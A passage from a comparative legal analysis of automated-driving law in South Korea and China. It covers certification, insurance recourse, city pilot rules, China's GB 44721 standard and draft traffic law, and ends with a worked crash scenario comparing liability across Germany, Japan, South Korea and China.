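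More than two years will therefore have passed between the start of the law and the first possible sale. 뉴스핌 attributes the delay to gaps in the rules. Asia Economy had reported that Autonomous a2z would sell its first Level 4 vehicle in 2026. The government's own forecasts had also slipped. In October 2019 it aimed for a full rollout of Level 4 in 2024, but by 2022 it expected driverless buses and shuttles in 2025 and cars in 2027. Germany also had a Level 4 law for years before it had an approved vehicle, so a lack of experience with prior approval can't be the only cause of the Korean delay.

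In July, the ministry planned to amend the Motor Vehicle Management Act before the end of 2026 to bring in the UN rules. South Korea would then have a written Level 4 standard and could in principle return to self-certification. But the UN rules rely heavily on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and a manufacturer can't reasonably audit itself.

According to 이데일리's *레벨4 자율차, 성능만 봐선 안돼…제작사 역량도 검증해야* (2026), Min Kyung-chan, an official at the Korea Automobile Testing and Research Institute, said in November that certification should cover the manufacturer's safety management and organisation, and what happens after the vehicle goes on sale, as well as the finished vehicle. This would fit the UN approach, but it would move South Korea even further from self-certification.

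### The insurer pays first

South Korea's Automobile Accident Compensation Act makes a car's keeper liable for deaths and injuries, including those in Level 3 crashes. The rule is much older than automated driving and appears in an English version of the Act from the 1990s. If the victim is a pedestrian or in another car, the keeper avoids liability only by proving the same three things as a Japanese keeper.

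Passengers have more protection. If a passenger is killed or injured, the keeper avoids liability only if the passenger caused the harm intentionally. The operator of a Korean robotaxi service, as keeper, therefore has to pay for a passenger's death or injury whether the software, another driver or a fallen tree caused the crash.

The amendment that took effect in October 2020 kept this system for Level 3 and added a way to pass the cost on. It works as follows:

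1. The victim claims from the keeper's insurer, which pays as it would after any other crash.
2. The car's driving data recorder shows whether the system or the driver was in control. Manufacturers and importers must install one, and the Act requires the recordings to be preserved.
3. A special committee investigates the cause and provides information about it.
4. If the driving system was defective, the insurer, or a keeper who has paid, recovers the money from the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act.

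Yoo reported on the plan in *Establishing Insurance System Including Mandatory Autonomous Vehicle Driving Information* when the cabinet approved it in March 2020. Insurers then added a clause for automated vehicles used by businesses. It covers crashes caused by a driving system malfunction or by hackers, according to Asia Economy's *Autonomous Vehicle-Only Car Insurance Launching from the End of This Month*.

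The Korean law gives insurers more help than German or Japanese law did at the time. Germany relied on general rules about claims that pass to the insurer, and the Japanese study group of 2018 only recommended that insurers and manufacturers cooperate. South Korea wrote the insurer's claim into the statute and created a body to find the evidence.

It is hard to tell how well this works, because there appears to be no published report of a case the committee has decided since it started in October 2020. Park Kyoung-Shin's article, written more than two years after that date, mentions none. It calls for a legal power to investigate and a duty to give the committee information, so that the committee can play a real role. Without these, the committee must ask manufacturers for evidence against themselves, a weakness it shares with the Japanese foundation that now investigates such crashes. It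 may also have had little to do, since there are few Level 3 cars on the road.

### What the law doesn't settle for Level 4

On 1 December 2026 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises members of parliament, published a report on insurance for Level 4 vehicles, summarised in 박진혁 (2026), *레벨4 자율주행 상용화 초읽기…국회 “車보험은 '미비'*. The rule that the insurer pays first also applies to these vehicles, but there are no rules on which data an insurer can demand from the manufacturer or service operator, or how it can demand them. An insurer may therefore compensate a victim and recover nothing from the company responsible because it cannot prove the cause.

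It is also unclear who else may see the records. The victim, the keeper and the service operator could all need them. The Research Service wants the law to define when each of them may have access, and to make accident investigation results available for both payment and recourse.

Insurers had been asking for access to vehicle data before the report. In June 2026 Cheon Ji-yeon of the Korea Insurance Research Institute said that insurers had difficulty obtaining it directly (홍지희, 2026, *자율주행차 데이터 공유 법제화해 보험사 접근성 높여야*). Cheon wants a common format and a legal duty to share the data. Insurers would use it to establish responsibility and to set premiums based on the risks of each driving system.

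The law should treat these two uses differently. After a crash, the insurer needs only a few minutes of records from one vehicle, and paying the claim gives it good reason to see them. To set premiums, it would need continuous data from whole fleets, including where people travel, and manufacturers could reasonably object that this reveals how their software performs. A law could grant the first kind of access without the second. But Cheon has a point about premiums, because an insurer that can't assess a new system is likely to charge more to be safe. She also expects expensive vehicles, complicated investigations and the cost of recourse to raise premiums.

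The Research Service also wants insurers to pay, before the final shares of responsibility are settled, the parts of a claim that are already clear. If a driverless shuttle injured a cyclist, for example, the insurer would pay the known hospital costs immediately, and the operator, the manufacturer and the control centre could resolve their dispute over blame afterwards.

Some Level 4 losses don't involve a collision. A hacker could publish passengers' travel records, or a control centre failure could stop dozens of vehicles at once. Car insurance was not designed for such events, so the Gwangju trial combines a business car policy and its clause for automated driving with general insurance. Samsung Fire & Marine covers up to 10 billion won per accident and 30 billion won a year for all the vehicles together, so three accidents at the per-accident limit would use up the year's cover.

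Recourse also depends on whether driving software counts as a "product" under the Product Liability Act. Lawyers at Kim & Chang, in the South Korean chapter of the Chambers guide, expect courts to have to decide this. If software doesn't count, insurers will have the same difficulty as in Japan when a separate company wrote the software. The manufacturer may also argue that one of the Act's exemptions applies to a defective design.

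Korean experts disagree about how much of the system needs to change. *Lv.4 자율주행자동차 보험제도 관련 법 개정 방안에 관한 연구* (Kim, Ki and Youn, 2024) proposes keeping the existing liability rules and compulsory insurance for Level 4 and insuring a remote supervisor as well, much as Germany has done. The National Academy of Engineering's committee on automated driving has proposed a "driving service provider", a company that would be legally responsible for the driving. According to Asia Economy's *Who Is Responsible in the Era Without Drivers?*, the idea draws on a 2024 British law that created a similar operator for vehicles without a user in charge.

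Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, went further at a parliamentary seminar in August 2026. He called for a single act covering permits, safety management, accident investigation, liability and punishment, because the present duties are scattered across several statutes (설재윤, 2026, *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*). He also wants courts deciding criminal liability to consider whether each person did their duty, not just the outcome.

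The simpler proposal seems sufficient for compensation, because a fleet's service operator is already the keeper and victims know whom to claim from. Designating a responsible company would mainly help with traffic fines and criminal charges, where the existing rules assume a driver. The missing data rules are a separate problem. Parliament could add them without passing a new act, and passing one would not guarantee that they were included.

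### Tesla and the trade agreement

While South Korea was working on certification for Level 4, a Level 2 system entered the country through the free trade agreement with the United States. Under the agreement, South Korea accepts American-built cars that meet American safety standards, even where Korean standards differ. The agreement first limited this to 25,000 cars a year per manufacturer, and a later revision raised the limit to 50,000. In November 2025 South Korea agreed to remove the limit. That month Tesla introduced "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is a driver-assistance system despite its name, for some American-built cars in the country.

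The United States has no federal safety standard for this kind of steering assistance. Tesla certifies the rest of the car, including the brakes and lights, and the driving software comes with the car. South Korea has agreed in advance to accept the feature even though, unlike a system approved under the 1958 Agreement, it has not passed any authority's examination.

Critics say this puts Korean companies at a disadvantage. Korean rules on steering assistance largely follow those of the UN, which are stricter about what the driver must do. A Hyundai built in Korea has to meet them, but a Tesla built in America doesn't. Tesla can therefore sell a more capable system in Hyundai's home market and learn from its use on Korean roads. Hyundai could legally use the same route for cars from its factories in Alabama and Georgia, but shipping them to Korea would be expensive.

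The reply is that the advantage is still small and the driver remains responsible. 신지훈 (2026), in the newspaper column *자율주행 빗장 걸어 잠근 사이···한국 자동차의 미래는*, cites Tesla Korea figures showing that 53,477 of the 238,968 Teslas registered in South Korea could use the system at the end of September 2026. Those 53,477 were about 0.2 per cent of all cars in the country. One likely reason the other Teslas couldn't use it is that many came from the company's factory in Shanghai, and the trade agreement doesn't cover those. Unlike the critics, 신지훈 complains that too few Koreans can try the technology and that companies have too little opportunity to test it as a business.

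Both sides could accept a change to the Korean standard that allowed well-supervised systems of this kind. Korean manufacturers could then offer them too, and South Korea could set conditions, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching, though these wouldn't automatically bind American-built cars. If crash data showed that the Tesla system was dangerous, the government could try to invoke the agreement's road safety exception, but it would need good evidence and could expect Washington to object.

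Crashes involving the system also receive less scrutiny than Level 3 crashes. The driver and keeper are liable as usual, and the insurer pays. But the special recorder and the investigation committee are for autonomous vehicles, which normally don't include Level 2 cars. An insurer that suspects the software caused a crash has to find the evidence itself or get it from Tesla.

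## China: city pilots, the 2026 national standard and the draft traffic law

China has not yet written automated driving into national statute, as Germany, Japan and South Korea did early on. Cities wrote the first detailed rules, then four ministries started a pilot programme, and national technical standards followed. A bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law, in force since 2004, had its first reading in August 2026. Until it passes, the national traffic law covers only vehicles that a person drives.

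### Local rules before national law

Shenzhen was the first Chinese city to legislate on automated driving, with regulations that took effect in August 2022. Because it is a special economic zone, its legislature may adapt national laws within the zone, whereas ordinary local legislation must conform to them. This account comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide whose compiler used several language models and tried to verify the result with experts in China.

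Under the original Shenzhen regulations, if a vehicle with a driver was responsible for a crash, the driver had to pay. If the vehicle was fully automated and had no driver, payment fell to its owner or manager, the nearest Chinese equivalent of the keeper. Anyone who had paid for a crash caused by a defect could recover the money from the manufacturer or seller. Shenzhen amended the regulations in May 2026.

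Shenzhen also keeps its own catalogue of approved vehicles. Since March 2026 its traffic police have registered Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from either this catalogue or the national one, for use within Shenzhen. The vehicles must send safety data to a government platform. While the system is driving, they may not serve as school buses or carry dangerous goods.

Beijing's regulations took effect in April 2025. They cover infrastructure, operation on the road, safety and legal liability, and they apply to private cars as well as buses and taxis. Under measures the city adopted in October 2025, a company must test with a safety officer, a trained person who can take control, before testing without one. Beijing recognises test results from other parts of China, so a company that has tested elsewhere does not have to start again.

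Local rules differ on responsibility for traffic violations and crashes. In Jiaxing, near Shanghai, police take action over a violation against the driver or safety officer if that person was in control, and against the vehicle's owner or manager if the system was driving. In Xinjiang, a manufacturer that denies any link between a crash and the automated driving function must prove there was none. Chongqing's regulations, in force since November 2026, leave crash responsibility to the general traffic rules.

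### From tests to paid service

Most local rules have a stage between testing and paid service, usually called "demonstration", in which vehicles carry people or goods on a trial basis. To move up a stage, a company needs a certain mileage at the stage below, and the required mileage varies a great deal.

| Place | Main experience required | Remote supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen | 15,000 km of local tests before anyone may leave the driver's seat empty, then 8,000 km of driverless tests before driverless demonstration | Company must be able to monitor and intervene remotely |
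| Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong | 200,000 km of tests, 100,000 km of demonstration and, for passenger services, 10,000 passengers before paid service | At least one for three vehicles |
| Xinjiang | 5,000 km of tests before demonstration with a remote supervisor | Permitted |
| Shanghai | National approval, registration and transport licences before commercial service | One for each vehicle, or one for up to three with approval |

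Pingshan lets up to five matching vehicles pool their mileage towards the 15,000 km. The South Korean transport ministry set the same distance and vehicle limit about seven weeks later, though the match may be a coincidence. The distance is weak evidence of safety in both places. Jiangmen's combined 300,000 km is stronger evidence. A company that covered it without a crash could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its system crashes less than about once per 100,000 km.

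A Pingshan company may charge for driverless rides only after each vehicle has also completed 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration. A vehicle that averages 25 km/h reaches 1,000 km in 40 hours. The 240-hour option helps only vehicles that average about 4 km/h or less, such as those that spend most of their time waiting.

Small delivery robots and street sweepers have their own rules. Chinese officials call them "functional driverless vehicles" because they have no cabin or driver's seat. The Shenzhen district of Pingshan includes sweepers in its rules for these vehicles, while Longgang, another Shenzhen district, leaves sweepers out but includes security patrol vehicles. A firm that cleans streets in both districts therefore has a local procedure in Pingshan but has to look for another route in Longgang. In October 2026 the city of Jining in Shandong deleted a clause that had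 allowed experiments with such vehicles outside the normal number plate system, though it didn't ban them.

The differences between city rules are somewhat useful, because a city can try a rule before it applies nationwide, and the places with the most experience can set the strictest or most relevant thresholds. But each city gains from attracting companies, and a company that wants to run a national fleet has to learn the rules in dozens of local documents, many of which expire after two or three years.

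### Shanghai and the number of remote supervisors

Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026 and run for five years. They require one remote supervisor for each driverless vehicle. A company can apply to the city's joint working group to use fewer supervisors, but one person may never watch more than three vehicles.

The ratio of supervisors to vehicles determines how much labour a driverless fleet saves. Suppose a company runs 300 vehicles around the clock, with supervisors in three eight-hour shifts. At one to one it needs 900 supervisors a day, as many as if each vehicle had a driver. At one to three it needs 300. The rule applies to tests and demonstrations, where saving labour isn't the main purpose, but a company that hopes to make money later will want evidence from running at one to three. German law doesn't fix a number, and in the Japanese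 town of Eiheiji one person can watch three carts.

Assigning few vehicles to each supervisor makes sense if several may need help at the same moment. When a heavy storm begins, for example, every vehicle in the district may reach the limits of its operating conditions within minutes, and a supervisor with three vehicles has to choose which to help. The case for more vehicles per supervisor is that each vehicle must reach a safe stop by itself, so the supervisor is needed to get it moving again, not to prevent a crash. Shanghai also requires that safe stop, which weakens the case for keeping one supervisor per vehicle for long.

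If a vehicle can't continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes. If this means they must arrive by then, and they average 30 km/h in city traffic, no part of the service area can be more than 7.5 km from the nearest team. After a crash that injures someone or deploys an airbag, the company must stop the activity immediately, report the crash within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days.

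Shanghai also requires companies to get approval before they install any software update during demonstration operation. Vehicles must send data continuously to a public platform, and if the connection fails, the company must suspend the activity until it fixes the problem. For commercial service, the measures only refer to other permissions. The vehicle model must be in the national catalogue, each vehicle must be properly registered, and the operator needs the usual transport licences. Shanghai's legislature adopted a new taxi law on 20 November, but an October draft of it contained only a general promise to promote automated driving in taxi services.

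### The national pilot and the first Level 3 cars

A car model cannot normally go on sale in China until the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has admitted it to a national product catalogue. The police then register each car. This resembles type approval, but the standards are Chinese and the approval has no effect abroad, because China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement.

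China's industry ministry (MIIT) had no procedure for approving self-driving cars, so on 17 November 2023 it launched a pilot with the ministries responsible for the police, housing and urban development, and transport. The pilot covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that are ready for production and allows them on the road only in designated areas. Manufacturers take part in groups with the companies that will use the vehicles, and the ministries announced the first nine groups in June 2024.

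The pilot therefore requires the company using the vehicle to pay when a crash happens while the system is driving and the automated vehicle's side is liable. The company can then recover the money from others who were at fault, including the manufacturer, the developer of the driving system and the safety officer. Each vehicle needs accident liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan on top of the ordinary compulsory policy, so victims deal with a well-insured company, as they would with a German or Japanese robotaxi operator.

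On 15 December 2025, two years after the launch, MIIT admitted the first two Level 3 models. The Deepal SL03, an electric saloon from the state-owned Changan, may drive itself in a single lane in congestion at up to 50 km/h on a few named expressways in Chongqing. A version of the Alpha S from Arcfox, a brand of the Beijing carmaker BAIC, may drive itself in a single lane at up to 80 km/h on a few motorways and expressways in Beijing. The cars received special Level 3 number plates later that month and went first to fleet companies in the pilot, so the accident rule had a company to apply to.

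The limits are close to those in other countries. Changan's limit is below the 60 km/h in the original UN Regulation No. 157, and Arcfox's is below the 95 km/h that Mercedes reached in Germany. But Chinese officials approved named roads as well as types of road, so they can easily expand or withdraw the permission.

By August 2026 China had opened more than 57,000 km of roads for tests and demonstration, and vehicles had covered more than 220 million km in tests, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The figures come from MIIT, which both promotes and regulates the industry, and they don't include crash numbers. Level 3 remained rare compared with driver assistance. Xinhua put the share of passenger cars with Level 2 functions at 70.5 per cent in 2026.

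In September 2026 nine central government agencies set a goal of large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030, with highly automated driving on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets.

### The mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026

Companies must comply with Chinese technical standards labelled GB, while those labelled GB/T are only recommendations. China has had a GB/T standard for automated driving systems since September 2024. On 30 July 2026 it published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which will replace the recommendation when it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The new standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except automated parking, for which MIIT has drafted a separate standard.

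GB 44721 first requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle and to compile a safety file, the Chinese counterpart of the safety case. Inspectors review the file together with the manufacturer's processes.

The driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The standard sets requirements for switching the system on and off, for how it drives, and for how it communicates with the person in the car. A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the user can take over. Manufacturers must inform and train users.

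Inspectors then check the claims in the file through confirmation tests, which a third party carries out on a track, on public roads and in simulation. A separate national standard describes the method for each type of test. The simulation standard, published in January 2026, also covers the credibility of the simulation software. For example, if a manufacturer used thousands of simulated cut-ins in its safety file, the tester would repeat some of them on a track. A large difference between the results would cast doubt on the rest of the simulated evidence.

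MIIT states that GB 44721 covers all the core technical requirements of Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Chinese standard's additions mostly concern how to carry out inspections. Because all Chinese testers work from the same methods, the standard partly answers the objection that two authorities may apply the UN text differently. But it defines the attentive driver no more exactly than the UN text defines the careful driver.

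The nine agencies' 2030 plan aims for automated vehicles that are substantially safer than human drivers. Under the standard, a system only has to match a good driver for its model to be approved, so the plan's goal depends on manufacturers improving their systems beyond what the law requires.

The same vehicles are also subject to mandatory standards for cyber security and software updates, and driving data recorders have been mandatory since 1 January 2026. A planned standard would connect vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving to company platforms and a national supervision platform, so that safety events reach the authorities in a common format. In November 2026 a standards committee published six draft guidelines on AI in vehicles, which would not be binding. Two cover the development and testing of end-to-end models, which Japan raised as a problem for the UN rules.

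### Data and maps

Automated vehicles constantly record their surroundings, and Chinese law treats some of this data as sensitive. Collecting precise coordinates together with images or laser scans of a street counts as surveying, which requires a licence.

Under Shanghai's surveying law, in force since 1 October 2026, geographic information that vehicles collect for navigation or to create or update maps must go directly to a company qualified to make navigation maps. A carmaker without that qualification can't build its own map from its cars' recordings and has to work with a qualified firm. From October 2027, two mandatory national standards will also regulate how vehicles collect and process location data.

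Companies that send vehicle data abroad may also need an official security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, depending on the data. There are nine categories of exemptions. Guidelines that eight agencies issued in January 2026 help companies decide which data count as "important", using 51 criteria in 27 categories. The guidelines cover algorithms, training data, images of the surroundings, routes and maps, and they treat access from abroad to data stored in China as an export.

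If a German carmaker tests a Level 4 system in Shanghai and its engineers in Stuttgart want to watch a recording of a near miss, opening the file falls under the rules even if it stays on a server in Shanghai. The engineers may need approval first, or the company may have to employ a team in China to do the analysis.

These rules also affect common technical standards. A safety file relies on evidence from the road, and a company may not be free to show a foreign authority the evidence it collected in China. Even if China's requirements closely match the UN text, manufacturers may therefore have to collect much of their evidence twice.

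### The draft traffic law

The State Council approved the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 11 June 2026, according to MLex's *China cabinet approves Road Traffic Safety Law overhaul to spur autonomous driving* (2026). Government agencies had consulted the public on earlier drafts in 2015 and 2021, and the 2021 draft had one new provision on automated driving. The 2026 version has 170 articles, nine of them in a chapter on automated vehicles.

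The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, first discussed the bill on 25 August and then invited comments until 26 September. NPC Observer expects the bill to pass after three readings (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). The committee's next session ran from 2 to 6 November, and the proposed agenda in 新华网's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026) doesn't include the traffic law. The bill appears not to have had a second reading by early December, so the text may still change.

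Article 95 of the draft defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the entire driving task in place of the driver under its operating conditions. Driver assistance performs only part of the task. This matches the line between Level 2 and Level 3, though the draft doesn't use the levels. A car with only driver assistance counts as an ordinary vehicle, as does an automated vehicle when its system is switched off.

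刘言's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), a report in the China Youth Daily, quotes the law professor Zheng Zhifeng on why this distinction matters. Some users of driver assistance have trusted it too much and failed to take over in an emergency. Zheng expects a legal definition to make it harder for manufacturers to blur the difference in advertising. He also notes that the draft would be the first national law to recognise automated vehicles as legal.

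Under Article 96 an automated vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before its manufacturer could get approval or an import licence. A qualified testing body would carry out the test, and the police ministry is responsible for its content. The test would be similar to a driving test and separate from the technical inspection under GB 44721, which MIIT organises. A draft standard for the traffic rules test went out for comment on 3 September.

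The same article makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for ensuring that the system itself prevents anyone from switching it on outside its operating conditions. Japanese law puts more of this duty on the driver. The Chinese draft also prohibits unauthorised changes to the driving function.

Article 97 covers traffic violations. Article 98 would let the police retrieve a vehicle's data after a crash that happened while the system was on, and would require the manufacturer or importer to cooperate with the investigation. Article 99 would apply compulsory insurance to automated vehicles, with the specific rules left to the State Council, and encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover. The draft doesn't settle whether manufacturers will have to contribute to the compulsory insurance, which only owners and managers buy under the general rule in Article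 22.

Article 100 would require manufacturers to protect data and to supply it to the police for registration, traffic management, violations and crash investigations. Importers would have to appoint a suitable organisation in China to do this for their vehicles. Under Article 101, the police ministry would organise risk assessments of automated driving functions with other ministries. The authorities could suspend or ban the use of a dangerous system and order a recall.

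Article 102 requires manufacturers and importers to train owners and managers, supply clear manuals and videos, and describe the operating conditions truthfully. Article 103 leaves two subjects to later rules. The police ministry would lead the work on how to conduct the traffic rules test and handle violations. The other subject is how to regulate functional driverless vehicles.

The draft doesn't create a national permit for driverless services, and its chapter on automated vehicles doesn't mention remote supervisors. Article 85 requires the driver to stop after a crash, help the injured and call the police, but the draft doesn't assign these duties to anyone when a vehicle has no driver. Japan assigns them to the supervisor. In China, companies would still have to rely on local rules such as Shanghai's.

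### Fines go to the manufacturer

If an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule while the system is on, Article 97 of the draft law requires its manufacturer or importer to "accept handling", a literal translation of the Chinese phrase for dealing with the police over a violation, including any fine. If the company believes the violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function, it has to prove this. Apart from its rough English, the unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, matches the wording in 吴为's *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026), a report in the Beijing News.

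Suppose a speed camera records a Level 3 car at 95 km/h where the limit is 80. Under the draft's general rules, the police notify the owner, who has thirty days to respond. The owner replies that the system was driving. The police ask the manufacturer for the data and find that the system was on at the time. The manufacturer must accept the penalty unless it can prove, for example, that the owner had altered the software or pressed the accelerator.

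The burden of proof falls on the company with the best access to the evidence. An owner could hardly prove that a software fault caused the speeding. But the draft doesn't specify who must show that the system was on, so the procedure is incomplete until the police ministry writes the detailed rules. If the owner must show it, access to the recorder matters even for a small fine.

A related problem is that police at the roadside can't see whether a person or a system is driving. MIIT published a draft lighting standard in October 2026 that would allow blue-green lamps on vehicles with Level 3 or higher systems. The lamps would light up automatically when the system is on, and nobody could switch them on by hand. The draft would make them optional, but the city of Huzhou already requires an external light that shows the driving mode.

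A fine alone would have little effect on a carmaker. Under the draft, a person who causes a crash while using a phone at the wheel would be fined 200 to 500 yuan and might also have their licence suspended for three months. A company can easily pay such amounts and has no driving licence to suspend. Even a thousand violations caused by the same software error might add up to only half a million yuan in fines. The power in Article 101 to suspend a system or order a recall is the more serious threat, and records of violations would help the police decide when to use it.

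The draft also doesn't mention the developer of the driving system, which may be a separate company. Under Article 97, only the manufacturer or importer is responsible for violations, so a carmaker would need a contract to pass the cost on to the developer. Once in force, the national law would override Jiaxing's local rule, which makes the owner or manager responsible.

### Compensation follows the ordinary rules

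Article 97 of the draft covers only traffic violations. A company that accepts a fine doesn't become liable to the injured person as a result, although the violation may be useful evidence against it. Some reports suggest that the draft settles liability more generally. Xinhua cites experts who believe the draft clarifies liability for automated vehicles under different operating scenarios, and Zheng explains Article 97 by saying that it would be inappropriate to look for the driver's responsibility after a crash if the system was driving. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) is more exact, describing responsibility for traffic violations.

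For compensation, the draft keeps the general system. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. What happens next depends on who was involved:

- Between motor vehicles, the side at fault pays, and if both were at fault they share the loss in proportion.
- If a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist who did nothing wrong, the vehicle's side pays the full amount.
- If the pedestrian or cyclist was partly at fault, the vehicle's side pays less.
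- If the vehicle's side was not at fault at all, it pays no more than 10 per cent.

For example, a pedestrian might step out in front of an automated car so suddenly that no driver could have stopped. If the loss beyond the compulsory insurance is 400,000 yuan, the vehicle's side owes at most 40,000. If the system should have braked earlier, the vehicle's side may owe most of the 400,000. The amount depends on fault, and the draft doesn't explain how to judge the fault of software. A court could ask whether the system broke a traffic rule or whether an attentive driver would have avoided the collision, and these tests can give different results.

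"The vehicle's side" is also vague, since it could mean the owner, the service operator, or the person who switched the system on. The 2023 pilot solved this for its own vehicles by naming the company that uses them, but no such rule would cover a private Level 3 car after the law passes.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI, but it did not try to fill the gap. Article 11 covers crashes of automated vehicles and vehicles with driver assistance, for which courts are to determine compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. If a defect caused the crash, the victim may claim against the manufacturer or seller under the Civil Code's product liability rules.

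For driver assistance, the opinion covers the common situation where the driver was careless and the car was defective. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, the victim can claim against both, and each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. If the court assigns 70 per cent of a 100,000 yuan loss to the driver and 30 per cent to the manufacturer, the victim has to collect 70,000 yuan from the driver and 30,000 from the manufacturer. If the driver can't pay, the manufacturer doesn't have to make up the difference.

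The opinion helps more with evidence. A court may order a manufacturer, seller, operator or other holder of the data to provide true and complete records of the event if they are needed to establish the cause. The order can cover driver assistance as well as automated driving. Some defendants have withheld records even after an order, so the effect will depend on how judges respond when a company refuses.

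The opinion also provides remedies for people whom a company misled about a car's level of automation or abilities. Together with Article 102 of the draft, this puts pressure on companies that sell Level 2 cars under names that suggest a higher level of automation.

### Driver assistance and the moment of takeover

Most new cars have driver assistance, so the courts have dealt with Level 2 far more than Level 3. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published cases that lower courts should follow in similar matters. In one, a drunk man fitted a device that defeated the car's check for hands on the wheel, switched on driver assistance and moved to the passenger seat. A court convicted him of dangerous driving because a person who uses driver assistance remains the driver, even from another seat.

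This gives a clear answer at Level 2, and the draft gives a fairly clear one for fines while a Level 3 system is on. Article 97 applies while the function is active, and Article 95 treats the car as an ordinary vehicle when it isn't. Critics object to the lack of a rule for the takeover between the two, which can last several seconds.

Suppose a Level 3 car on an expressway approaches an unexpected lane closure and the system signals the driver to take over. Four seconds later, the driver puts down a phone and grips the wheel, which switches the system off. The car hits a barrier a second after that. On a literal reading, the system was inactive at the time of the crash, so the driver was in control of an ordinary car. Yet the driver had one second to understand a situation that the system had been tracking for much longer.

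The gap could also influence design, because a manufacturer whose system gives up control early will have fewer violations on its record than one whose system keeps trying to avoid the collision. GB 44721 limits this to some extent by regulating how the system exits and how the user takes over. But a technical standard can't determine who pays the fine or compensates the victim when the driver had a fair warning and was still too slow.

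The draft's chapter on automated vehicles also doesn't specify what a Level 3 driver may do while the system is on. Another part of the draft bans handheld phone calls and watching videos at the wheel, and the chapter doesn't lift that ban. Japan's law expressly lifts its equivalent ban, and Germany allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic. A Chinese driver who watched a film during automated driving could argue that the system was the driver, but a police officer could read the ban literally.

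The police ministry could settle some of this when it writes the rules on violations. For instance, it could keep the manufacturer responsible for a fixed number of seconds after the driver takes over, unless the driver did something reckless. The data recorder can supply the times. But the ministry's mandate under Article 103 covers violations, not compensation, so the rule for civil claims would have to come from the legislature at a later reading, or from the courts after the first serious crashes.

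## Two crashes worked through under the four laws

This section applies all four laws to the same two invented crashes to show where a difference in wording changes the result. Both crashes happen in March 2027, and each vehicle has every permission it needs. The sums use round exchange rates of 170 yen, 1,700 won and 8 yuan to the euro.

Each cell in the tables carries a mark:

- "statute" means that a binding rule, including decrees, ministry rules and court directives, settles the point;
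- "inferred" means that lawyers or scholars must derive the answer from general rules;
- "pending" means that it depends on a law not yet in force, mainly China's draft traffic law and Japan's planned bill.

### A Level 3 car hits a stationary car

A private car drives itself at 60 km/h on a motorway, within its operating conditions. Its owner, who bought it in 2025, sits behind the wheel and reads the news on a phone. In the lane ahead, a car has broken down with its hazard lights on. The system doesn't recognise the stopped car and gives no warning, and the owner's car hits it. A passenger in the broken-down car breaks a leg and some ribs but recovers fully. Her treatment costs 40,000 euros and she loses 60,000 euros in earnings, so her loss is 100,000 euros.

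The table uses payment limits that the country sections did not give. South Korean compulsory insurance pays up to 30 million won for an injury, depending on its severity, and up to another 150 million won if a disability remains. Chinese compulsory insurance pays up to 18,000 yuan for treatment and up to 180,000 yuan for lost earnings, care and similar losses. The Korean amounts date from 2016 and the Chinese ones from 2020.

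| | Germany | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Keeper's insurer (statute) | Keeper's compulsory insurer (statute) | Keeper's compulsory insurer (statute) | Car's compulsory insurer (statute) |
| Compulsory insurer's share | All 100,000 euros (statute) | 1.2 of 17 million yen, 7% (statute) | At most 30 of 170 million won, 18% (statute) | 198,000 of 800,000 yuan, 25% (statute) |
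| Who owes the rest | Nothing left | Keeper (statute) | Keeper (statute) | "The vehicle's side", here the owner (inferred) |
| Recourse | Manufacturer, under the old product liability law (statute) | Manufacturer (statute) | Manufacturer, by an express claim (statute) | Manufacturer or seller (statute) |
| Proof in recourse | Insurer proves the defect; the log shows who was driving (statute) | The same, with help only from a voluntary inquiry (statute) | The same, with help from an investigation committee (statute) | Claimant proves the defect; a court can order the data (statute) |
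| Traffic fine | Probably nobody (inferred) | Probably nobody (inferred) | Probably nobody (inferred) | Manufacturer or importer, perhaps also the user (pending) |
| Prosecution | User or engineers, if negligent (inferred) | User or engineers, if negligent (inferred) | Engineers, if negligent; user mostly exempt (inferred) | Unlikely for this injury (inferred) |
| Takeover request four seconds before impact | Both user and system have duties, without a time limit (statute) | User must be able to take over at once (statute) | User must respond without delay (statute) | No rule for the handover (pending) |

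The passenger has a solid claim in all four countries. In Germany, Japan and South Korea she claims against the keeper's side, and a software failure doesn't excuse the keeper. In China she needs a finding that the car's side was at fault, which should be easy after the car hit a stationary vehicle with its hazard lights on. Even the compulsory insurer's share depends on this finding, because the limits for her injury would fall to a tenth, 19,800 yuan in total, if the car's side were not at fault. China's vague phrase "the vehicle's side" causes no trouble here because the owner was also the user. If the owner had lent the car to a friend, the passenger might have to argue about which of them owed her the remaining 602,000 yuan.

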